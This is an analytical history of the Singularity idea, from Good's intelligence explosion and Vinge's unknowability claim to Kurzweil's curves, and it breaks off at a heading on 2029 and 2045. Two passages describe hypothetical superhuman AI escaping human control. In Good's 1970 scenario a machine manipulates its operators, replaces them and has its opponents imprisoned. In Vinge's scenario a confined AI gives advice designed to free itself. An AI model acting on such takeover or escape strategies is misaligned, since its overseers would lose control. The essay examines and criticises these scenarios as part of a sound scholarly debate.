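# The Singularity as popular belief: the claim that superhuman AI cannot be known or controlled, and its critics around 2007

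## The idea of an intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1982

The Singularity is the supposed point at which artificial intelligence (AI) passes human intelligence and the future changes beyond what people can foresee. Newspapers covered the idea in September 2007, when several hundred engineers, scientists and futurists met in San Francisco for the Singularity Summit. One Associated Press story from the meeting appeared as GlobalSpec's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007) and, two days later, as China Daily's *Fear the machine* (2007). The futurists in the story saw technology "hurtling toward a point where machines will become smarter than their makers", after which human life would change in ways almost impossible to conceive. In the San Francisco Chronicle, Abate's *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (2007) also described computers that improve themselves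 without human approval, and gave two possible outcomes, a kindly android or a mob of killer machines.

The story combines three claims. The first is that self-improvement, an AI system's work on making itself or its successors more capable, keeps accelerating as better machines make still better machines. The unknowability claim is that people cannot foresee what happens once superhuman AI exists, here meaning AI that does better than the best people in every intellectual field. The uncontrollability claim is that people could not direct, limit or stop such AI. Everyday examples show that these claims are distinct, though it is easy to assume that one follows from another.

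Proving that AI will improve itself at growing speed would not settle whether people can foresee the result, and proving that they cannot foresee it would not settle whether they can stop it. A nuclear chain reaction runs away because each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms, but physicists can still calculate roughly how much energy a given bomb will release. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, but the croupier can stop the wheel. Tides are beyond anyone's control, but they do not run away, and sailors can predict them with a tide table.

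Predicting what an agent will do next is different from predicting how things will turn out. The British statistician Irving John Good, who did more than anyone to shape the idea of runaway self-improvement, gave an early example with a machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a computer's proof that the two base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbooks often draw an extra line from the top of the triangle to its base, but the computer compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. Side OA equals OB, side OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the triangles match and the base angles are equal. Good thought some of the machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have come up with. A programmer who could not predict the steps could still predict that a sound theorem-proving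 program would print a valid proof, if it printed one at all. That prediction is only as reliable as the programmer's knowledge of the program's goal and its ability to reach it.

Prediction also differs from control. A parent cannot say what a toddler will do in the next minute, but can pick the toddler up and leave the room. A doctor may know the course of an incurable disease and be unable to alter it. Whether control requires prediction depends on the method. Someone who wants to approve each step a machine takes has to understand the steps, but a locked door or a power switch works without that understanding, as long as the machine cannot get at the lock or at the person holding the key.

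Near the end of his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made two predictions. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a machine far cleverer than any human within the twentieth century, and he wrote that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The century ended without such a machine. The second prediction cannot be tested, because it does not specify what the transformation would consist of. Good was usually willing to make predictions that could be proved wrong. In 1958 he had allowed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a really useful artificial brain, assuming that anyone managed it within a century. That gives a date between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. The missed dates count against Good as a forecaster, but they do not refute the mechanism he proposed,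 because machines that design machines might still set off an explosion at a later date, such as 2040.

### A remark in an obituary

The word "singularity" first appears in this history in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing, and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

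The remark concerns technology in general and does not mention AI. In the 1950s, weapons would have been at least as natural an example as computers. Ulam also recorded that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and expected it almost at once, but none came. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles towards no value, not even infinity. If Ulam chose the term carefully, it suits the claim of unknowability better than the claim of runaway growth, but he may just have liked the sound of it. The remark is a single sentence about how things appeared, from a conversation reported after von Neumann's death, and it contains no argument that such a point exists.

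Von Neumann had come closer to describing a mechanism in lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. The lectures discussed automata that build other automata. Von Neumann held that this process degenerates below a certain level of complexity but can "become explosive" above it, with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, judged that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. This was a form of the uncontrollability claim, made seven years before Good spoke of an explosion.

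### Good's argument

Good first set out the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text deals with early artificial neural networks, and the explosion takes up a few lines near the end. Good predicted that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly" occur, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. He wrote that whether this brought Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

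He also worried about speed. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size, so there would be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on ordinary computers, because their gradual progress would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

In his 1962 essay, Good proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably match the latent intelligence of a human baby, and with "a further small percentage increase in cost" that of the baby Newton, or better. Its builders would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good predicted that an explosive development in science would follow. In a note, he defined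 "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science, a demanding but finite standard.

Good condensed all this into one paragraph of his 1965 paper, which nearly everyone quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design "even better machines". There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

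The early steps of the argument hold up fairly well. They concern what would happen if somebody built a machine that was better than everyone at everything. That definition assumes a great deal, and a sceptic can doubt that anybody will build such a machine. If human engineers did build one, it would be a better engineer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their design unless that design was already the best possible. The improved machine should then be a better engineer still.

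Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because a series of improvements does not have to add up to an explosion. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, and each successor adds half as much as the one before it added: 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 2. Good's definition and his premise about design can both be true in this case. Or suppose the gains stay the same size but each new design takes twice as long as the last. Progress then keeps slowing, although it never stops. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise, which he did not state, about how much progress a given increase in research effort or ability produces. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that many people had since questioned the word "unquestionably".

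Good had been more guarded in an essay three years earlier, although he used "unquestionably" there too. He thought it only "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it.

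### The missing premise

A small growth model shows how much hangs on this. Let I stand for a system's capability, and let the speed at which capability grows depend on how much of it there already is:

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the rate of growth, and the constant k sets its pace. The exponent p expresses the returns, so doubling I multiplies the rate by 2 to the power p. A system twice as capable makes progress about 1.4 times as fast if p = 0.5, twice as fast if p = 1, and four times as fast if p = 2. In all three cases, as in Good's paragraph, each system is better than the last and better systems make faster progress.

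If I = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, the solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2, where t is the time in years.

| Years elapsed | I if p = 0.5 | I if p = 1 | I if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

With p = 2 the curve goes to infinity at year ten. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into exactly ten years. With p = 1 every doubling takes just under seven years. With p = 0.5 the doublings get slower, with the first taking a little over eight years and the second almost twelve. After one year, however, the three curves are still within one per cent of one another, so it would be hard to tell early on which one the world was following.

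Growth can deserve to be called an intelligence explosion, Good's term, even if p is not above 1. He asked for progress far faster than any science had seen, and a large k can supply that. If k is 1 a year and p is 1, capability grows about 8,100-fold in nine years but does not reach infinity on any date. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth can also be slow, since at 2 per cent a year it needs almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. Showing that p is 1 or less would rule out capability reaching infinity on some date, but would not, by itself, rule out a very disruptive decade. Economists and AI researchers later tried to measure the returns, but Good had no such figures in 1965.

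The model is a crude illustration. There is no agreed unit for I, and the shape of the curve depends on the scale used. The exponential case, for example, becomes a straight line if the logarithm of I is plotted instead. The power law is also a choice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the same equation, points out that if growth follows I × log I instead of a power of I, capability grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date.

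No physical process reaches infinity, because something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of materials or time, limits it first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes otherwise, and treats the vertical line as a sign of where the model must stop matching reality. Such a curve can still be a good description of growth up to that point.

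Human population is the classic case. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a growth curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the equation has the form used above, with an exponent of about 2, and gives an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not really believe this, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960); he wanted to draw attention to the growth itself. The curve fitted the past estimates and the next three decades well, but from about 1993 growth began to fall behind it as birth rates dropped, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounted. Thorstad concludes that anyone predicting an intelligence explosion has to show that fast growth will last while intelligence rises by many orders of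 magnitude, and that pointing to fast growth now does not show this. But growth that eventually slows can still bring great change first, as when world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975.

### The docile machine

Good asserted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but not that people would lose control. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people "need ever make" on the condition that it could be kept under control. A reader in 2007 could easily have missed this condition. Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007), an announcement on a popular technology site, quoted the paragraph but stopped at "need ever make". Yudkowsky ended the quotation at the same words, as does Organism.earth's page of quotations from Good. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* prints the rest, including Good's comment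 that it is curious how seldom anyone makes the point outside science fiction.

Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it. But people would already need enough control over the machine to get an honest and complete answer. A docile machine would give them one, but it would hardly be the machine they were worried about. Good doesn't explain in that paragraph where the docility would come from. He was still hopeful, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

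Five years later, Good sounded more anxious. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he again expected the machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the dangers. He also discussed the most common answer to them, keeping a hand on the power switch. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Good wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be well paid. It could pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

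The story is a good argument against relying on the switch alone. It is a weaker argument that nothing would work, because in the early steps the machine only gives advice, which people could refuse. It also shows that foresight may not help much, since Good could write down the whole sequence in advance and the operators in his story still lose control.

The machines of the day were nowhere near this. The journalist Brad Darrach (1970) visited the Stanford Research Institute to see Shaky, a robot on wheels that a young scientist there introduced as "the first electronic person". Darrach watched the scientist type an order for it to push a block off a platform.

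Good never settled how to give the machine the right motivation. In 1958 he wanted designers to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which requires somebody to work out beforehand what serving them involves. By 1982, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he observed that philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years, and said one could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the solutions, including those in ethics. This approach again depends on the machine being docile. People would not have to finish moral philosophy before building it, but they would have to trust a machine whose ethics nobody had designed.

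Good said little about foresight beyond the word "unimaginable". Julius Lukasiewicz went further in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), which Muehlhauser's timeline also excerpts. He thought a "merely intelligent man" would probably be unable to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible. He took the difference in intelligence to be reason enough. But the geometry proof shows that a person who knows a machine's aim can know where its steps lead without foreseeing the steps themselves. Lukasiewicz made his point about prediction only in passing, but from 1983 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it central to the Singularity.

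## Vinge's claim that the future beyond superhuman AI is unknowable, 1983 to 1998

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first encountered the problem of minds cleverer than his own as a writer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The experimenters would try the device on chimpanzees first. His younger sister told him that, apart from the chimpanzee, the story sounded pretty dull. He wrote the chimpanzee's story and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". The magazine Analog published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966, but when Vinge proposed a sequel about a superintelligent human, the editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it, saying nobody could write it.

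Campbell had a point. A novelist can call a character a genius, but to show the genius at work, the novelist has to supply the brilliant ideas. A crime writer can make a detective seem quicker than the author by choosing the murderer, planting the clues, and spending a month on a deduction that the detective makes in a second, but a human being still had to think of every idea on the page.

*If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025), a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, argues that Campbell's objection is silly, since he had printed stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. It adds that people can describe dogs even though they cannot imagine being one. The dog is a good example because it shows that people can describe a mind from outside without knowing what it is like from inside. Space travel is a weaker example because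 writers in the 1940s could work out a flight to the Moon from Newton's laws, but had no such laws for minds.

In January 1983, Vinge took the difficulty from fiction into forecasting with a short opinion piece for the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) reproduces the page. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

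### The black hole

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the equations give infinite values at the centre of a black hole. The centre is surrounded by a boundary, the event horizon, and no light or other signal can escape from inside it. Popular accounts of the Singularity often confuse the centre with the horizon, although the two suggest different things about the future.

Vinge had the centre of the black hole in mind. He explained in 1998 that he liked the word "singularity" because it suggests "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) added that nothing has to become infinite, and that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The point about infinity fits the physics well. When the equations give infinity, most physicists conclude that the theory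 has stopped working, and they look for a better one that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. But somebody may one day fill that gap in the theory, so the black hole does not support Vinge's claim that what lies beyond is "intrinsically" less knowable.

The event horizon would not have been a better analogy for Vinge's claim. Astronomers cannot see inside a black hole, but they can measure its mass and predict the orbits of the stars around it. People also receive no signals from any part of the future, so the lack of signals does not distinguish the time after the Singularity from any other future time. Either way, the black hole only illustrates the claim that superhuman AI would make the future unpredictable, and the claim still needs separate evidence.

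### The NASA paper

Vinge gave his reasons at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented that March at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The paper begins with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was about thirty years away mainly because hardware had improved steadily for several decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so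 Vinge committed himself to dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

In December 2026 that window is still open, with four years to run. AI already does better than the best people in some fields, but Vinge's prediction required more than superiority in a single field such as chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997, eight years before the window opened. The routes other than AI are harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a network and its users "reasonably" count as a superhuman mind. Vinge remarked in the same paper that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. In an interview that Kelly (1995) published as *Singular Visionary*, he gave a looser date, saying that if his ideas were true the Singularity would happen within 50 years, or by about 2045.

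The hardware forecast depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge reported the range of opinion at a workshop in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes about 50, so hardware would catch up around 2007 on the first minority's estimate and around 2042 on the second's. The later date falls outside Vinge's window. He also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after machines were substantially more powerful than brains.

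Vinge based his account of the consequences on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because the only way to test a new design is to let the animal live or die with it. Humans can test ideas in their heads by imagining what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still. Vinge concluded that the world was entering a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and that progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds at still shorter intervals. He quoted Good, who had described this last process as an intelligence explosion.

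The comparison makes a reasonable case that some kinds of progress would speed up, especially where a simulation can replace a trial. It is less convincing where results take time to appear, as when doctors follow patients for five years to see whether a drug works. Speed alone also would not make the future unknowable, because people could still understand events by going over them slowly afterward, as they can replay a film that was too fast to follow.

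Vinge saw this gap. He called a mind that is like a human one but faster "weakly" superhuman, a description that fits the crime writer's detective. He said that "strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Campbell's objection was to the strong kind, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe precisely.

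Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In that case, he thought, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Single-processor speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, mainly because the chips got too hot, but manufacturers kept raising total computing power by running many processors in parallel.

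Vinge was sure, however, that the Singularity would happen if it could. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress would continue even if every government in the world were terrified of the result.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that nobody could control a superhuman machine. A weapon its owner cannot control offers little advantage, so a government that believed him would have little reason to race to build one. Vinge's best answer is that each small step toward such a machine brings an advantage, and no single step looks like the fatal one. That may be right, but then the outcome depends on what competitors believe and whether they can check up on each other. Governments do sometimes agree to give up a useful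 weapon, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind soldiers, but AI has far more uses and would be much harder to give up.

### Why Vinge thought people would lose control

Good's forecast depended on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile. Vinge did not believe it would be, and wrote that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". But rabbits did not design people, choose what people would want or build the houses people live in, so Vinge needed further arguments. He gave one against each of the two obvious precautions.

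The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house and have limited contact with your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Three years for you would be about a minute and a half for them. Over a few years of your time, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

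The prisoner in this story wants to get out, but a machine might not. The escape also depends on the masters taking the prisoner's advice. They could ask only for things they can check, such as a mathematical proof, and ignore the rest. A prisoner who knows very little about the masters might find it hard to trick them, even with a long time to think. But masters this cautious would gain much less from their prisoner than a rival who took all the advice, and Vinge would have expected the rival to win.

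He said this openly about the other precaution, building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that make Isaac Asimov's fictional robots protect people. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would then favour the more dangerous model. This is true if safety always reduces ability, but it need not. Brakes make a car more useful because a driver who can stop can go faster, and a customer may well pay more for a machine that reliably does what it is told.

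Vinge thus expected both precautions to fail largely because somebody would not take them. His case for uncontrollability rests as much on rivalry between people as on the machine's abilities. It hardly depends on unknowability, since his confidence that the prisoner would escape is itself a prediction about a superhuman mind. Nor does it require strong superhumanity, because the prisoner differs from a human only in speed.

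Vinge still saw some hope, because small actions can have very large effects and people are free to choose the starting conditions, though they may not know which choices are right. He was most interested in enhancing human minds, which he called intelligence amplification. Vinge (1993) thought this was probably a much easier route than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He suggested entering joint teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, designing software that helps groups work better together, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet might lead to the Singularity before anything else did.

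Vinge had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer, but admitted that it had not proved so. A reader of his draft pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition had also shaped the human brain, and Vinge thought that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder. He was sure only that enhancement projects might give people more options. By 2005 he had a better reason for them, which was that enhanced researchers could keep up with events and perhaps guide them if the change took years. He was much gloomier about a change that took less than 100 hours.

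Vinge thought that people might find the future strange even if they got what they asked for. In the best case, he wrote, minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a person who lived for ever would have to grow into something with little resemblance to the original.

### From "cleverer" to "unknowable"

Vinge put the unknowability claim most strongly to Kelly, who quoted him as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He never set out the argument for it step by step, but it comes to something like this:

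1. People will create minds much cleverer than their own.
2. After that, what happens in the world will depend mainly on what those minds decide and invent.
3. People cannot foresee what much cleverer minds will decide and invent, just as animals cannot foresee what people will.
4. So people cannot foresee what will happen in the world.

The claim that people will create superhuman minds is an ordinary forecast, and we will eventually see whether it is right. The claim that those minds will determine events is plausible if they are numerous and powerful, but cleverness alone does not guarantee control, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Even if these minds take charge, they will have to work with the same laws of physics and the same planet as everyone else.

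The argument depends mostly on the claim about foresight, which is easy to infer mistakenly from the novelist's problem. If an AI is cleverer than people, it more or less follows that they cannot imagine what it will think of. It does not follow that they can predict nothing about the result or could not understand it afterwards. Nobody in Leipzig in the 1720s could have imagined the cantata that Johann Sebastian Bach would produce for the following Sunday, since imagining it in detail would have meant composing it. But the congregation could predict that there would be a cantata, roughly how long it would last, and that its words would suit the day. They could also follow it when they heard it. Critics after 2007 made a similar point using chess.

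The congregation could not predict the music, and Vinge could fairly say that the music was what mattered. If superhuman minds invent ten new technologies as important as electricity, it helps little to know that all ten will obey the law of conservation of energy. This limit on forecasting is serious, but it is old. Nobody in 1800 could have fully described a transistor, because that would have required most of the work of inventing it, and it was humans who invented it in 1947. New ideas are hard to foresee whoever has them. Superhuman AI would bring more of them sooner, so people could plan less far ahead, perhaps years or months instead of decades.

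Although Vinge claimed that the future beyond superhuman AI is unknowable, his 1993 paper makes several predictions about it, for example that minds will exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows. He said he had "only analogies to point to" for the period just after the Singularity, which describes a weak forecast.

### The 1998 comments and Vinge's reply

Five years after the NASA paper, the economist Robin Hanson organised the first sustained criticism of it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he wanted to keep people on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge answered each of them, and the argument continued for two weeks in September on a mailing list for Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to extend human life and abilities.

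The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "Singularity" for three claims: that the curve of progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that the result is unpredictable. He doubted the third claim even if the other two were true. He noted that saying nobody could know the result is much stronger than admitting that we don't know it. Anyone who believed the result was unknowable would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell which actions would help. This is a serious problem for Vinge, because his hope of choosing good starting conditions makes sense only if people can say something about where different conditions lead.

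Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economics would explain part of their behaviour. More ambitiously, he suggested that its creators would be able to choose its values, and that it would then reshape the world to suit those values. To predict the future, people would need to work out which values the creators were likely to choose. He allowed that a mistake might give the machine values that nobody intended, and that even given the right values, it could be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would serve them best.

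This method of prediction works only if engineers can reliably give a machine its values, because Bostrom's forecast starts from those values. So whether people can control a superhuman AI largely determines whether they can predict what it will do.

Hanson rejected Vinge's claim that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. He denied that minds form a hierarchy in which each is incomprehensible to those below it. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have a general language and can reason about things far outside their experience, as physicists had shown by learning a great deal about quantum computers in a few years. Groups of people also understand things that none of their members could grasp alone. Hanson expected the future to get gradually harder to foresee the further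 ahead one looked, as it always has, with no point beyond which it was unknowable.

In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney questioned whether even simple animals are as helpless as the comparison suggests. He pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people. Their instincts contain a crude model of human behaviour that is good enough for their purposes. By analogy, people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. But a rough model can be right nearly every day and still miss the event that matters most, as the cockroach's does when somebody puts down poisoned bait.

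In his reply, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. The intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a "more level-headed view" plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. It would be like a person whose vast unconscious processing supplied extraordinarily good hunches, which is fairly easy to imagine. He restated his position more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He agreed with several commentators that nothing would become infinite, and said the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". The physicist Michael Nielsen had argued that physics and computer science already show some things to be impossible for any machine,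 and Vinge accepted that there are clear goals no superhuman mind could reach.

Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge did not rebuke them, but he evidently did not think speculation about superhuman minds was hopeless. He said that he enjoyed it himself, and that it was "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

Vinge conceded less about speed. The philosopher Max More doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow human-level AI, which can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. He observed that human-level minds had existed for a long time without working out how to make better ones. A superhuman mind would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so More expected a surge without a sudden break. Vinge said he hoped for a slow change but still believed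 it would be extremely fast, based on the same comparison between natural selection, human thought and faster machines.

In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording on unknowability but said that the real disagreement was now about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of progress might produce a world nobody today can picture, but Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he saw two problems with that. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in economic growth.

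Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. That is a fair reply to the second problem, but this kind of reply can be used to defend a theory for decades. Hanson then supposed that growth did follow total computing power once machines did most of the work. The economy might then double every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade. He was not sure that even this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, though it would disrupt most people's plans.

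Vinge offered no calculation in return. He said only that superhuman intelligence might arrive soon and that progress would then be harder to understand, and he did not specify what would follow. Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. This was a little harsh, because Vinge had also claimed that the changes would be harder to understand. But this milder claim was much less distinctive than the one Vinge had made to Kelly, and he had given no way to measure how much harder to understand the future would become.

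In the same exchange, Vinge was unsure that any of this would happen. On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He put first a very fast change arising from huge numbers of small networked computers. He put second no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own systems. In his reply to More he had described this failure with a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. He did not claim that the law was true, but he took the possibility seriously enough to give a talk in February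 2007 on what would happen if the Singularity never came.

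## How the Singularity became a popular belief, 1999 to 2007

When Vinge and Hanson argued about the Singularity in 1998, their readers were mostly subscribers to a mailing list. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience. He had built the first reading machine for the blind, so his forecasts carried more weight than a novelist's. According to the magazine article *Kurzweil's law* (2001), his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was a best-seller and revived a debate about machine intelligence that had languished for years. Kurzweil set out the theory behind his forecasts in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and expanded it to more than 600 pages in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

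### Kurzweil's curves

Good's intelligence explosion starts when a machine can design machines. Kurzweil thought that progress had been accelerating since the origin of life, because each stage of evolution or technology supplies the tools for the next. As a technology gets cheaper, people also put more money into it, which raises the growth rate. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but he expected another to replace it. Self-improving AI has a smaller part in this theory than in Good's, since it keeps the trend going once human engineers are too slow.

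Kurzweil's best example was computing. In his 2001 essay, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year after that. The growth continued through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. This is good evidence that computing power can keep growing after one kind of hardware reaches its limits, but Kurzweil wanted a law for technology as a whole.

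He wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total assumes each decade runs throughout at the rate it reaches at its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. For the same reason, there is no way to check the 2005 book's prediction that the first 20 of those years would be over by 2014.

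Kurzweil's evidence for the general law was a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For milestones from the first cells to the World Wide Web, it plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the Web.

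People remember recent events better and care about them more, so anyone who lists the turning points of history will probably name more from the last century than from any century of the Bronze Age. This bias can produce much of the straight line on Kurzweil's chart without any law of progress. A historian who drew the chart in 1907 would have found the milestones clustering around 1907. Kurzweil replied that 15 lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. But most of the compilers lived within a few decades of one another, so their agreement does not remove a bias they share.

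Kurzweil also wrote that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage in every period. The apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. Kurzweil accepted that growth would stay finite but said it would look vertical to people who had not enhanced their brains.

### The dates 2029 and 2045

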